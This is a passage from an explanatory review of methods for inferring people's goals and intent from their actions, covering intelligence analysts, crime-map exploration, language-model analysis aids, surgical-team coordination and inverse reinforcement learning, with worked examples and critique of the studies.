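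Suppose ten slices have passed, numbered 0 to 9. A goal about the nuclear programme occurred in four of them, most recently in slice 6, so its frequency is 0.4 and its recency is 0.7. A goal about one cleric occurred in only two, but one of them is the current slice, so its frequency is 0.2 and its recency is 1. If the two measures count equally, commitment is 0.55 for the nuclear programme and 0.60 for the cleric. If frequency counts four times as much as recency, the figures are 0.46 and 0.36, so the nuclear programme ranks higher. Santos and colleagues do not give the weights they used.

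Both measures track attention, which is an imperfect guide to commitment. An analyst who answers her most important question with a single search would seem less committed to it than to a minor question that took all afternoon. The rules for ending a goal are also imperfect. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory report, the model treats a goal as satisfied when the analyst says it is, or when she has collected information on all the concepts related to it. She could collect all that information and still not know the answer. The model treats a goal as abandoned when none of her actions has triggered it for a set time, so it could mistake two days of meetings for abandonment.

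The *action network* represents how the analyst is pursuing her goals. The software cannot observe her stage of work, so the network includes a *hidden Markov model* that infers it from her logged actions. The three stages are searching for evidence, going through documents and examining evidence. The eight kinds of logged action include searching, opening a document, saving a passage and linking evidence to a hypothesis.

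To estimate the analyst's intent, the software starts with the goals that have the highest commitment. It spreads activity from them along the links of the rationale network and selects the goals that end up most active. It then uses the action network to infer what kind of work she is doing. The result describes what she is working on but does not include a reward function, so it could not predict, for example, how long she would delay a report to get a second source.

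### A test on the logs of eight analysts

Santos and colleagues tested the model on logs collected by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which contained 5,613 events from eight analysts with the same assignment. They wanted to find goals that two analysts shared, so that the software could introduce the two. They chose four pairs who had searched in different ways and reached different conclusions, and ran the model seven times, each time with 25 consecutive events from each analyst.

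On average, 74% of the shared goals that the model found were relevant to the assignment, compared with 43% for a simpler model that only listed the concepts each analyst was interested in. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the result is fragile because there were only four pairs, and one analyst belonged to two of them.

A bigger problem is that the researchers treated the words of the assigned questions as the analysts' true goals. A program that ignored the logs and returned the assignment would have got a perfect score. If two analysts had independently started to wonder who controlled the nuclear budget, inferring that shared goal would have counted as an error. The measure also ignores any goals that the model missed. The test therefore shows that the model could filter out concepts unrelated to the assignment better than a list of interests could, but not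 whether it found the goals that the analysts developed for themselves.

A second test compared how early the two models found what two analysts had in common, using 40 events from each analyst. The intent model identified their shared goals (Iran's nuclear programme and its clerical leaders) in the fifth time slice. The interest model listed "cleric", "nuclear" and the country's name in the eighth. An early result would be useful because introducing the analysts to each other helps less once both reports are nearly finished, but the test covered only one pair.

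These two analysts reached very different conclusions. One concluded that there were fissures among the clerics but no deepening divide among those loyal to the revolution, while the other concluded that the clerics actively opposed the regime. The researchers see such differences as a reason to bring people together, because colleagues who think alike tend to get stuck at the same point. But the Air Force Research Laboratory report gives conflicting accounts of how alike these two were. One passage says they always fall into the same cluster when software groups the eight analysts by their searches, reading and reports. Another says they always fall into different clusters when grouped by their searches.

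The team also used the logs to test a way of detecting malicious insiders. They simulated five insiders by altering the records of real participants, then compared a model of each person's interests and knowledge with the hypotheses in that person's report. With the best of three measures, they identified four of the five and wrongly flagged no one. Analysts who know that their searches can be used against them may search differently, which would make their goals harder to infer.

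### When questions and beliefs both change

An analyst might run a new search because her question has changed, or because she has learned something relevant to the old one. The *Double Transition Model* in Yu and Santos's *On Modeling the Interplay Between Opinion Change and Formation* consists of two graphs and distinguishes these two kinds of change.

Each node in the first graph is a question, and a link joins two questions if a permitted change, such as adding or removing a condition, turns one into the other. Each node in the second graph is a state of the person's knowledge, represented as a network of probabilities, and each link is a change such as learning a new fact. The person's overall state is a pair of nodes, one from each graph, and their reasoning is a walk through these pairs. Five questions and eight states of knowledge would give 40 possible pairs.

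Yu and Santos use the example of a person judging whether a university that charges about $42,000 and accepts 7.7% of applicants is in the top tier. If she reads about another university, she moves to a new node in the knowledge graph. If the question no longer includes the fees, she moves in the question graph. Her opinion at any point is the probability that the answer to her current question is yes, given her current knowledge.

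The researchers tested the model by simulating an advocate who learns to persuade others that a university is excellent. They set each simulated person's goal by choosing how much that person wanted to reach agreement and how reluctant that person was to change their mind. Reinforcement learning then solved the forward problem of finding good actions for those goals.

*Capturing a Commander's decision making style* (Russell, Santos and colleagues, 2017) applies inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to commanders in an online naval warfare game. A state is a stage in the commander's decision process, including his focus and beliefs. His actions are the tasks he carries out on the way to a decision, and a higher reward means he is nearer to his goal. IRL computes a reward for each action, and the software uses his past behaviour to recommend what he might have done himself. The researchers designed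 scenarios to evaluate rational, intuitive and spontaneous decision-making styles.

*Analysis of Computational Models to Describe Individual Decision-Making Process* (Kim, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2019) applies the framework to the naval game Steel Ocean and to data from a test of supervisory control. It compares models of a couple of individuals in various circumstances and reports that the models captured individual characteristics. An aid that adapts to each commander needs models that differ between people, but those differences need not reflect different goals. For example, the models of two commanders who both want to protect their fleet could differ because one habitually scouts first.

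The method of computing rewards affects how far it can separate goals from habits. *An Application of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Estimate Interference in Drone Swarms* (2022) sets out one such method in detail, using simulated battles between two teams of drones. The reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ is

r(s, a, s′) = 100 · P(a | s) + Δ(s, a, s′)

where P(a | s) is how often that team chose the action in that state, and Δ is a correction. The algorithm looks for corrections that give every trajectory of one team a higher total than any trajectory of the other, while keeping the largest correction as small as possible.

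If a team attacked on seven out of ten visits to a state, attacking starts with a reward of 70, whatever the reason for the attacks. The reward function is therefore mostly a record of what the drones did, much like the reward that Rawat and Rust describe as fitting any behaviour perfectly. One of the models has 3,925 states and 4,751 links. It comes from 100 trajectories of at most 50 steps each, or at most 5,000 steps, so most links can represent only a single event. Most states have only one recorded action, so that action starts with the full reward of 100.

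The naval studies may have computed their rewards differently. The drone study also involves no human decisions, since its "cognitive styles" are distances that the programmers set. A "rational" drone stays closer to its allies than a "spontaneous" one. But exact situations rarely recur in an analyst's log, so researchers who applied this formula to one would see what she did but learn little about what she wanted.

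### Predicting the next click

Many analysts explore data on maps and charts, where the software can record every click. If it can predict the next click, it can load the data in advance or make the points the analyst is likely to want easier to select. Wan, Garnett and Ottley (2018), in *Learning and Anticipating Future Actions During Exploratory Data Analysis*, tried this with a map of 1,951 crimes reported in St. Louis in March 2017. Each crime is a dot whose colour shows which of eight types it is.

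They also used a hidden Markov model, but here the hidden state is the user's attention. It consists of a place on the map, a colour, and a number w between 0 and 1 for how much place matters compared with colour. The probability of clicking on a dot is

w · (closeness to the place) + (1 − w) · (match with the colour)

Closeness follows a bell-shaped curve around the place, and the match term spreads its probability evenly over all the dots of the chosen colour.

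The software keeps 1,000 guesses about the user's attention and updates them after every click, a technique called *particle filtering*. It first shifts each guess slightly, because attention drifts. It then scores each guess by how probable the user's click would be if that guess were correct. Finally, it draws 1,000 new guesses from the old ones, favouring those with high scores.

Suppose the map shows 14 arsons, and the user clicks on one far from everything else she has looked at. One guess is that she is interested in arson and that place hardly matters, with w at 0.1. This guess gives the click a probability of 0.9/14, or about 0.064. Another guess is also that she is interested in arson, but with w at 0.9, which gives the click a probability of 0.1/14, or about 0.007. The first guess is nine times as likely to be picked in each draw, so after a few such clicks nearly all the guesses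 will be that she is looking for arson across the whole city.

Thirty people recruited online each answered six questions, such as how many arsons took place in the afternoon or evening. From the third click onwards, the software predicted which 100 dots the person was most likely to click next. The next click was on one of those dots 98% of the time when the question was about one area of the map, 95% when it was about one type of crime, and 93% when it was about one type of crime in one area.

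A random set of 100 dots would have included the next click only about 5% of the time. But the task was easier than the percentages suggest, because participants had to click every relevant dot to answer correctly, and the three examples that Wan and colleagues describe involve 43, 14 and 85 dots. Once the software has inferred the area or type of crime, a set of 100 can include all the relevant dots without predicting which one comes next. The researchers also dropped trials with wrong answers or fewer than five clicks, which left 78 of 180. The results therefore describe people who had a fixed goal and followed instructions carefully, and Wan and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to open-ended work or to users whose interests change.

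Even a perfect prediction of a user's clicks can leave their purpose unclear. Wan and colleagues suggest that an investor might look up thefts near a possible business site. A police officer planning patrols could click on the same dots. The software would predict both users' clicks equally well, but the investor might want to know about insurance costs, and the officer what time of day most thefts occur.

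### Right about the click, wrong about the interest

*A Unified Comparison of User Modeling Techniques for Predicting Data Interaction* (Ha, Monadjemi and colleagues, 2022) provides direct evidence of this gap by testing eight user models on logs from four experiments, including one with the St. Louis crime map. Six of the models can predict the next data point a user will select, including the hidden Markov model from the original crime study. Five can estimate which data attributes the user focuses on, such as the location or type of a crime. An ensemble, which averages the other models, does both.

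The best model for each type of question on the crime map was right 93% to 98% of the time with sets of 100 points. Accuracy was much lower when people had more freedom. In one experiment, participants searched 3,000 short posts for signs of an epidemic in a fictional city, and no model reached 50%. In another, people browsed data on company boards without an assigned task, and the best model reached 51%.

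In the fourth experiment, participants were asked to choose a committee of ten from 180 fictional politicians. The best model scored 67%, but a random set of 100 politicians would have scored about 56%, because it would include more than half of the total. The epidemic results look stronger when compared with chance, since a random set of 100 posts would have succeeded only 3% of the time. The models had learned something about what those participants wanted to read, but not enough for an aid to rely on.

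The researchers also checked whether the models had identified the right attributes. For questions about one type of crime in one area, users needed to consider both type and location, but only two of the five models identified both. The hidden Markov model identified only location, yet it still predicted users' next click more than 90% of the time, so its predictions alone would not have revealed the error.

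In the committee experiment, the models inferred preferences that may not have existed. Two researchers compared each of 12 participants' choices with the full list of politicians and found no noticeable preference for any attribute, such as age or occupation. Yet every model inferred a preference for every participant, often with high confidence. With only about ten choices per person, a mild preference would have been hard to see, so some of the models' findings could be correct. But the models often gave different answers about which attribute a participant preferred, so some of the findings must be wrong.

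Ha and colleagues trace these false alarms partly to the models' assumptions. The hidden Markov model assumes that users favour some attribute and estimates only which one. Another model allows for no preference, but treats it as one option among many and so rarely selects it. An aid based on either model could warn an analyst that she is neglecting women or younger politicians when her choices are balanced. Two of the methods come from statistical tests that can find no evidence of a preference. These would be safer if the designers used them to report that result and had enough data.

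### Language models that interpret the log

Click models use the position and colour of a dot, but not the content of the document it represents. A language model can also use the document's content, and can suggest a purpose that nobody listed in advance. Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2025) used one in *Proactive VA* to offer help to people who seemed stuck while exploring data.

Researchers watched ten postgraduate students search a stream of messages for public safety incidents. The students thought aloud, and the researchers matched their comments to the log of their actions. They identified 105 problems. In 53 cases the student had trouble understanding the data, in 23 the student did not know how the software worked, and in 29 the findings were incomplete, wrong or contradictory. Long pauses and repeated actions often accompanied these problems.

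The resulting software, ProactiveVA, looks for these signs. If a user pauses for longer than a set time or keeps returning to the same items, a language model (DeepSeek-V3) infers the user's goal from her recent actions and the data involved. For instance, if she hovers over several messages that mention a fire, it may infer that she wants to know where the fire is and offer to find out. If she agrees, the software operates the charts and filters for her and displays each step. A separate check compares her notes with the data and points out errors.

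Ten other students then did the original task with ProactiveVA. On average, they each reported about four incidents and 11 details, compared with two and five in the first group. Their accuracy was 95%, compared with 78%. Zhao and colleagues did not assign people to the groups at random, and most of the second group had research experience with large models and human–computer interaction, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Participants also copied an average of eight of the software's suggestions into their notes, so it could have improved the results by being good at finding incidents, without understanding what anyone intended.

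While participants in the study explored the data, the software made an average of 13.5 suggestions per person and carried out 8.5 of them. Some of the rest went unnoticed, so the share of wrong guesses is unclear. Participants specifically mentioned six cases in which the software had misjudged their intent. It sometimes kept helping with the previous task after they had moved on, failed to connect their current work with what they had done earlier, or treated stray mouse movements in a crowded display as a sign of interest.

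Zhao and colleagues also tested the software on 100 analysis tasks, and human experts rated its task completion 4.4 out of 5. But the software was told what each task was, so it did not have to infer anyone's goal. The researchers suggest that future studies compare users' intentions with the software's suggestions. A stronger language model would probably lose track of the task less often, but it would still have trouble telling from a three-second pause whether an analyst was confused or thinking.

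*Agentic Reasoning and Refinement through Semantic Interaction* (Tang, Abulikemu et al., 2025) describes VIS-ReAct, a system that infers intent from more deliberate actions. Analysts arrange documents on a screen, group them, highlight passages and attach notes, while a language model writes a report based on the arrangement. When an analyst changes something, ordinary code lists the differences between the old arrangement and the new one. One language model then infers what she meant by the changes and plans how to revise the report, and a second makes the edits.

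The researchers tested VIS-ReAct with GPT-4o mini on fictional intelligence reports about terrorist plots. They constructed 35 pairs of arrangements, each with ten documents, and compared three ways of updating the report:

| Measure | Write a new report | Edit without inferring intent | Edit after inferring intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of changed paragraphs that needed changing | 75% | 98% | 95% |
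| Share of paragraphs needing changes that changed | 100% | 65% | 83% |
| Share of edited sentences related to the new arrangement | 35% | 58% | 56% |
| Share of changes in the arrangement that the report reflects | 69% | 53% | 68% |

Adding the inference step made the edits more complete, partly by supplying context, and reduced their precision only slightly. For example, an analyst might note that M is buying explosives from H. The version without this step could copy the initials into the report without explaining who M and H were.

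The inferred intent could be wrong even when the edits are better. The researchers made the changes themselves, and the measures count whether the right paragraphs and names appear in the report. Suppose an analyst highlights a man's name because she has just ruled him out as a suspect. An update that calls him a leading suspect would mention the right name in the right paragraph, and could score well on all four measures. Tang and colleagues had no analysts use the system, and they say it is unknown whether the inferred intent matches what people intend. But the system records each inference, so an analyst could review and correct them.

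Another approach starts from the analyst's own question. *Intent Graph* (Yang et al., 2026) describes a system in which she types a question about a dataset and a language model breaks it down into more specific ones, following a fixed grammar. For example, an analyst who asks whether a neighbourhood is getting safer might mean fewer crimes overall, fewer violent crimes, or less risk for a person walking home at night. The system shows these alternatives as branches of a graph, and she can follow one, go back and try another. A second graph links concepts such as safety to the columns of data that could measure them, so she can object if the system has measured the wrong thing.

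This avoids guessing a purpose from clicks, but the analyst must put her question into words before she has seen much of the data. She can revise it later by moving around the graph. The system does not yet learn from how she uses the charts it produces, though Yang and colleagues plan to add this. They have designed a user study but not yet run it.

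## Inferring the goals of a team and spotting where members differ

A surgeon who changes her goal without telling her team may endanger the patient, because the anaesthetist, the nurses and the perfusionist (who runs the heart–lung machine) act on what they think she intends. A decision aid for a team therefore has to infer each member's goals and check whether they are compatible. Researchers have tested such aids mainly in simulated operations and computer games, where they can find out what each member intended, and have little evidence yet from real operating theatres.

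### What changes when several people act

In a team, what happens next depends on the *joint action*, the combination of what everyone does. Each member sees only part of the situation. For example, a sterile drape separates the surgeon from the anaesthetist, so the surgeon may not notice how fast a drug is going in. In a common mathematical model of such tasks, the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, each member has separate actions and observations, but the whole team shares one reward function.

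Members also act on beliefs about each other. Suppose an anaesthetist withholds a muscle relaxant because she thinks the surgeon is about to close the wound, but he plans another hour of work. Someone who applied IRL to her actions alone would infer that she wants to avoid the drug. She may share the surgeon's goal but be wrong about his plan.

Team researchers call the common understanding that prevents such mistakes a *shared mental model*. It covers the team's goals, plans and situation. *AI-Assisted Human Teamwork* (Seo, 2024) defines poor coordination as members having incompatible intents, which software can check for. Members' intents can differ and still be compatible. They can also be identical but incompatible, as when two nurses both go to fetch the same instrument and one wastes a trip.

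### Two plans for one drug

*Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (Seo, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses an example from heart surgery. Patients on a heart–lung machine receive heparin to stop their blood from clotting, and afterwards the anaesthetist gives protamine to reverse it. Protamine can cause a life-threatening reaction, so it should be given over five to ten minutes. Heparin is always given all at once, and a resident might assume that protamine is too. In one documented case, a resident made this mistake even though a senior anaesthetist was supervising.

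The researchers' method calculates the probability of each combination of plans from what both people have done so far. If x₁ is the surgeon's plan and x₂ the resident's,

P(x₁, x₂ | record) ∝ P(x₁) · Π π₁(a₁ | s, x₁) · P(x₂) · Π π₂(a₂ | s, x₂)

where P(x) is the prior probability of a plan, π is the person's policy under that plan, and Π multiplies over all the actions in the record.

Suppose the surgeon and the resident each have an 80% chance of expecting a gradual dose and a 20% chance of expecting a single dose. The probability that their plans differ is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. The resident has three opportunities to check the plan aloud before the surgeon asks for protamine, and he stays silent each time. He would stay silent at each opportunity 30% of the time if he planned a gradual dose and 60% of the time if he planned a single dose. Three silences are therefore eight times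 as likely under the single-dose plan, which raises the probability that he plans a single dose from 20% to 67%.

The surgeon then asks for protamine well before she is ready to remove the last tubes. She would do this 60% of the time if she expected a gradual dose and 20% of the time otherwise, so the probability that she expects one rises from 80% to 92%. The four combinations now have these probabilities:

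| | Resident plans a gradual dose | Resident plans a single dose |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon expects a gradual dose | 30.8% | 61.5% |
| Surgeon expects a single dose | 2.6% | 5.1% |

The probability that the surgeon's and the resident's plans differ has doubled to 64%, and nobody has given the drug yet. The surgeon's request alone would have lowered that probability to 25%, because the request fits the plan that most residents have. The request is evidence of a mismatch only when combined with the resident's silence.

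The formula assumes that the two plans are initially independent. If the surgeon and the resident agreed on the dose at a briefing that morning, 64% is too high. The formula also treats each silence as new evidence, so a resident who is naturally quiet would trigger the same warning. In the 5% of cases where both expect a single dose, their plans match, so software that looks only for differences would not warn them of a dangerous mistake.

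### Comparing how each member reasons

The group that modelled analysts' intent also modelled surgical teams. In *A Method to Improve Team Performance in the OR through Intent Inferencing*, Santos, Kim and colleagues represent each member's reasoning as a *Bayesian knowledge base*, a network of if-then rules with probabilities. One rule might give an 80% probability that a surgeon plans a certain operation if the patient has breast pain but no cancer. A standard Bayesian network needs a probability for every combination of conditions, but a knowledge base can leave out combinations whose probabilities are unknown.

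The network contains four kinds of statements: axioms (what a person believes about themselves, such as how experienced they are), beliefs about the patient and colleagues, goals, and actions. Given the evidence, the software finds the most probable set of statements for each team member. It then compares one member's goal with what a colleague believes that goal to be, and treats any difference as a warning of error.

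The researchers tried this on two cases. In the first, a 45-year-old woman with breast pain but no cancer needed two surgeons. The general surgeon planned for the plastic surgeon to reattach her nipples after the operation. The plastic surgeon thought his colleague was removing them permanently and did not reattach them, so the patient lost nipples she had expected to keep. The researchers modelled the general surgeon with 91 rules and the plastic surgeon with 84. When they gave the modelled plastic surgeon little experience of this operation, the model reproduced the misunderstanding, and when they gave him plenty, it produced the right plan. But they already knew the cause of the error when they wrote the rules, so reproducing it is a weak test.

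The second case involved an 18-year-old who needed surgery to remove his blind left eye. He had a tattoo of initials beside the right eye, which a nurse took for the surgical mark. Staff caught the mistake in time, but the researchers simulated what might have happened otherwise. The nurse's model included the belief that the surgeon would operate on the right eye, while the surgeon and the anaesthetist planned for the left, so the software would have found a gap. In the researchers' scenario, however, the surgeon and the anaesthetist then accept the nurse's mistake and operate on the right eye. Once all three agree, the gap disappears. To catch the error at that point, the software would have to compare the team's plan with the consent form.

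The researchers had not finished validating the models for the second case, and neither case shows how often gaps appear in operations that go well. Santos, Joo Kim and colleagues later extended the approach to patients whose condition changes during treatment (*Bayesian knowledge modelling for healthcare practices*, 2013). The approach still takes a lot of work because someone has to write dozens of rules for each person and each procedure.

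### Detecting misalignment in simulated heart surgery

In the protamine study, Seo and colleagues simulated 300 operations, and the resident had the wrong plan in 155 of them. Using only events up to the surgeon's request, the algorithm flagged 119 of these 155, a *recall* of 76.8%. It classified 66.3% of all the operations correctly, which implies that it raised a false alarm in about 65 of the 145 where the plans matched.

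In a second task, a scrub nurse asks a circulating nurse to fetch either sutures or a scalpel. The software can detect the request but not the item, so it has to infer which item each nurse has in mind from their movements and the stage of the operation. Five steps after the request, it caught 75.9% of misunderstandings. With the full record it caught 98.5%, but by then the circulating nurse may have delivered the wrong item.

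These figures are probably optimistic because the algorithm used the same policies that had generated the data, including the exact probability that a resident with the wrong plan stays silent. Nobody knows that probability in a real hospital.

Software that understood speech would have much more evidence to work with. Dias, Unhelkar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models to Detect Team Mental Model Misalignments*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 24 conversations between a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a perfusionist, half of them containing a misalignment. Experts rejected four as unrealistic and disagreed with the intended label of one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both classified the remaining 19 correctly. They graded severity much less accurately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right about three of the nine misalignments and GPT-4o about five. Newer models may grade severity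 better, but scripts written to demonstrate a misunderstanding probably make it easier to spot than in real speech, with its half-finished sentences and background noise.

### Learning how a team behaves

Seo and Unhelkar (2022), in *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, learn team members' policies from records of past teamwork instead of writing them by hand. Their algorithm, BTIL, models each member as having a hidden intent x, such as which box to fetch next, that can change during the task. It learns a policy π(a | s, x) and the probabilities with which intents change. People label the intents in some of the records. BTIL estimates the rest using its current policies, updates the policies from those estimates, and repeats until the estimates converge. Because each member has a separate intent, BTIL can also learn from teams that coordinated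 badly.

The researchers tested BTIL on 33 people, each of whom played two games with a software-controlled partner. In Movers, both partners have to lift each box together, so they need the same target. In Cleanup, each carries bags alone, so they usually do better with different targets. Participants selected their destination on the screen, so the researchers had a label for every step. The table shows how often the algorithm got the intended destination wrong in games it had not trained on.

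| Share of intent labels used in training | Errors in Movers | Errors in Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14% | 30% |
| 50% | 16% | 35% |
| 20% | 20% | 42% |
| None (random policy) | 72% | 77% |

A fifth of the labels was enough to do far better than chance, which matters because labelling intents is slow. But participants could pick up only the item they had selected, so their actions matched their stated intents more closely than they would in ordinary work.

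BTIL is a form of imitation learning, and the "intent" it infers is a team member's next subtask. It can infer that one partner is heading for a different box, but not that one cares more about speed and the other about safety. It also assumes that the team has a single reward function, which would be false for two consultants who disagree about whether to protect the kidneys or the heart.

### Deciding when to interrupt

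Some misalignments are harmless, and every interruption takes up the team's attention. Seo, Han and Unhelkar (2023), in *Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning*, therefore interrupt only when

g(x*, s) − g(x̂, s) > c + δ

Here g is the total reward the team can expect from state s onwards, x̂ is the inferred combination of intents and x* is the best one. The penalty for an interruption is c, and δ is an extra margin that makes interruptions rarer. If two partners are heading for different boxes but will meet on the way and sort it out, the difference in expected reward is small and the software does not interrupt.

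This rule acts on the most probable combination of intents, however uncertain it is. The researchers also tried a version that requires a minimum level of confidence. In the protamine example, the most probable combination has a probability of 61.5%, so the basic rule could interrupt the team, but a version that required 70% confidence would not.

They tested the rules on simulated teams in four tasks. The software inferred intents with over 80% accuracy in two tasks and about 60% in the other two. With a suitable margin, a fairly small number of interruptions improved performance in all four tasks, but no rule was clearly the best. The simulated members followed every recommendation, which people may not do.

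### Socratic

*Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) then tested the approach with people in two experiments. Each team paired one person with a robot character whose behaviour the researchers had programmed, so the software had to learn only the person's behaviour.

In the first experiment, forty people played Movers and a rescue game called Flood, and the researchers recorded a total of 160 games of each as training data. Participants labelled their intended destinations as they played and corrected the labels while watching a replay. The researchers trained BTIL on 30% of these labels, then tested the learned model by giving it an intent and simulating its behaviour. It completed the intended subtask within 20 steps 79% of the time in Movers and 58% in Flood. In most of the failures, it completed no subtask at all.

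The second experiment was a randomised trial with 30 people in each group. When Socratic detected a harmful misalignment, it paused the game and recommended a better plan, which the participant could follow or ignore. In Movers, the penalty for interrupting was one time step and the margin was five, so Socratic interrupted only if it expected a gain of more than six time steps. In Flood, the researchers set the penalty at zero because lives were at stake in the story.

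The Movers score is 150 minus one point for each step and each interruption. People with the coach averaged 90.8, and those without it averaged 78.6 (p < 0.001). In Flood, pairs with the coach rescued an average of 6.1 of the seven victims, compared with 5.3 for pairs without it (p < 0.01). Socratic interrupted an average of 3.9 times in Movers and 2.3 times in Flood.

The trial is good evidence that the coach as a whole improved performance in these games. It is weaker evidence that inferring intents helped, because Socratic could see the whole map, while participants saw only part of it and could not talk to their partner. A coach that announced the best plan at regular intervals without inferring anything might have helped as much, but the trial did not test one. The benefit could be smaller in an operating theatre, where people can ask each other what they are doing.

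The timing of the advice also caused some trouble. One participant wasted several moves because a suggestion came late, and in Flood, timing was the only point on which favourable ratings did not outnumber unfavourable ones.

### When members infer each other's goals

BTIL and Socratic infer what people will do next without estimating a reward function for each person. Multi-agent IRL does estimate one for each person, but many versions assume that each team member knows the others' goals. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) drops that assumption. In its simulation, a medic and an explorer search a grid for disaster victims. Only the medic can treat victims, and both must be present to evacuate one.

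The researchers first write several candidate reward functions, such as one that values only a member's own tasks and one that values only helping. After each of the explorer's actions, the algorithm updates the probability of each candidate, as the medic might while watching. It then uses maximum-entropy IRL to fit the medic's own reward function, simulating an explorer who behaves as the medic expects at that moment. It does the same for the explorer, with the roles reversed.

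The researchers knew the true weights because they had used them to generate the 16 recorded runs. These are the results for the medic:

| What the weight applies to | True weight | Recovered, with the explorer's goals known | Recovered, with the explorer's goals inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest victim | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Searching | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Treating victims | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
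| Evacuating victims | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Waiting | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Calling for help | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

In the last column, the candidates did not include the true goals, as would probably happen with real people. The recovered weights are still close to those in the middle column, so inferring the teammate's goals added little error.

Both sets of recovered weights are far from the true ones. The medic valued evacuation 21 times as much as waiting, but the recovered weights for the two are almost equal. Waiting may look valuable because the medic often has to wait for the explorer before they can evacuate a victim together. A simulated medic with the weights in the last column behaved much like the original, waiting for 7.8 steps per run instead of 9.0 and treating victims about as often. The weights could therefore help a coach predict what the medic will do, but using them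 to explain the medic's priorities would mislead the team.

The candidates also have to be reasonable. When the algorithm assumed that each member believed the other had the opposite of their true goals, the weights never settled. Wu and colleagues have not yet tested the method on human data.

### Agreement with human coaches

*AI Inference of Team Effectiveness for Training and Operations* (Hyland, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes *PSI-Coach*, software that monitors teams of three on a rescue mission in the video game Minecraft. Its designers modelled how goals and strategies lead to actions, including those of someone who is lost or confused. The software works backwards through this model to infer which goals most likely led to a player's actions. For example, a player who walks past a casualty may be on her way to a more urgent one, or she may not have noticed the casualty. PSI-Coach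 estimates the probability of each explanation and can prompt her if she seems to have made a mistake.

In one game, a medic kept entering rooms that teammates had already reported as clear. PSI-Coach intervened only when he was about to do it again. He turned round and afterwards used his teammates' reports more consistently.

With this method, PSI-Coach agreed with human coaches about interventions 42% to 68% more often than with a baseline method of inference (p < 0.05). These are relative increases, and Hyland and colleagues do not report the underlying rates. If PSI-Coach had agreed with the coaches 30% of the time using the baseline, it would have agreed 43% to 50% of the time using this method. How useful this agreement is also depends on how good the coaches are, and coaches can share a mistaken view of what a player is doing. The researchers have since built a version that is easier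 to adapt to new tasks, but have tried it only on simple examples.

### False alarms in a real operating theatre

Researchers have begun to collect data in real operating theatres, but mostly to study questions other than what team members' goals are. The review *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) describes wearable sensors whose heart-rate readings track workload and the phase of an operation, and software that detects structured team communication. Such signals can show that a surgeon is under strain, but not what she intends to do next. *From Multimodal Observation to Interpretable Suggestions* (2026) comes closer to coaching by looking for small changes in behaviour associated with better team performance, but it uses simulated procedures and does not infer goals.

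Seo and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less when lives are at stake. Whether that holds depends on how common real misalignments are. In their simulation, the resident had the wrong plan in about half of the operations. If that happened in one operation in a hundred, the same error rates would produce about 444 false alarms and eight correct ones in 1,000 operations. A team that heard more than fifty false alarms for every correct one would probably start to ignore the alarms.

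Pauses also carry risks. *Actionable Real-Time Modeling of Surgical Team Dynamics via Time-Expanded Interaction Graphs* (2026) cites a study of spinal surgery in which operations that took 15% longer had a 14% higher risk of complications. Difficult operations take longer anyway, so a short pause may add little risk, but an alarm while the surgeon is controlling a bleed could do harm in seconds. *The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room* reports that disrupted workflow and over-reliance on the software were among the main concerns in its interviews and focus groups.

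For a known risk like protamine, a checklist may work better. At the error rates above, the software would interrupt about 450 of the 1,000 operations and still miss two of the ten residents with the wrong plan. If the surgeon asked every resident how he intended to give the drug, she would ask about twice as many questions but could catch all ten. Inference is more useful when team members could misunderstand each other in too many ways to ask about. But most of these systems recognise only intents that someone has listed in advance, which Seo considers unrealistic for many tasks.

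## Separating goals from skill, beliefs and limited planning

The resident who expected to give protamine all at once shared the surgeon's goal of getting the patient safely off the heart–lung machine, and was wrong only about the drug. People's actions depend on their goals, but also on what they believe, how well they judge a situation and how far ahead they think. IRL methods usually infer only the goals and make assumptions about the rest, and a wrong assumption distorts the inferred goal.

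### Two readings of the same doses

In the vasopressor example, doctors treated 73% of the patients whose chance of reaching the target blood pressure would rise by 0.5 with a dose, and 40% of those whose chance would rise by 0.2. These rates gave a weight of 4.67 on reaching the target and 1.34 on avoiding a dose, so a dose was worth giving if it raised the chance by more than 0.29. The calculation assumed that the doctors knew how well the drug worked.

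Suppose they believe it is half as effective as it really is. They then expect gains of 0.25 and 0.1, and the equations become

0.25·B − D = 0.99

0.1·B − D = −0.41

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.15·B = 1.40, so B is about 9.33, while D is still 1.34. A dose is now worth giving for a gain of about 0.14. Doubling both weights would only have meant that the doctors chose more consistently, but only B doubles here, so the trade-off is different.

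Data from more patients would not show which reading is correct, because doubling the weight exactly cancels halving the expected gain. For a group with a real gain of 0.35, for example, both readings predict that doctors treat 57%. But the right advice depends on which reading is correct. If the doctors know how well the drug works, their own priorities favour leaving a patient with a gain of 0.2 untreated. If they underestimate the drug, their priorities favour treating that patient, and an aid would help them most by showing them the drug's real effect.

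A researcher could distinguish between the readings by asking the doctors what effect they expect treatment to have, or by showing them trial results and seeing whether their treatment decisions change. If the doctors already knew the effect, they would go on treating 40% of the poor responders, but if they had underestimated it and believed the results, they would start treating 63%.

### Why behaviour does not split into a goal and a way of reasoning

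Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is completely general. They define a *planner* as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner covers everything that stands between a person's goals and her actions, including her skill, biases and false beliefs. If p is the planner and R the reward function, her policy is

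π = p(R)

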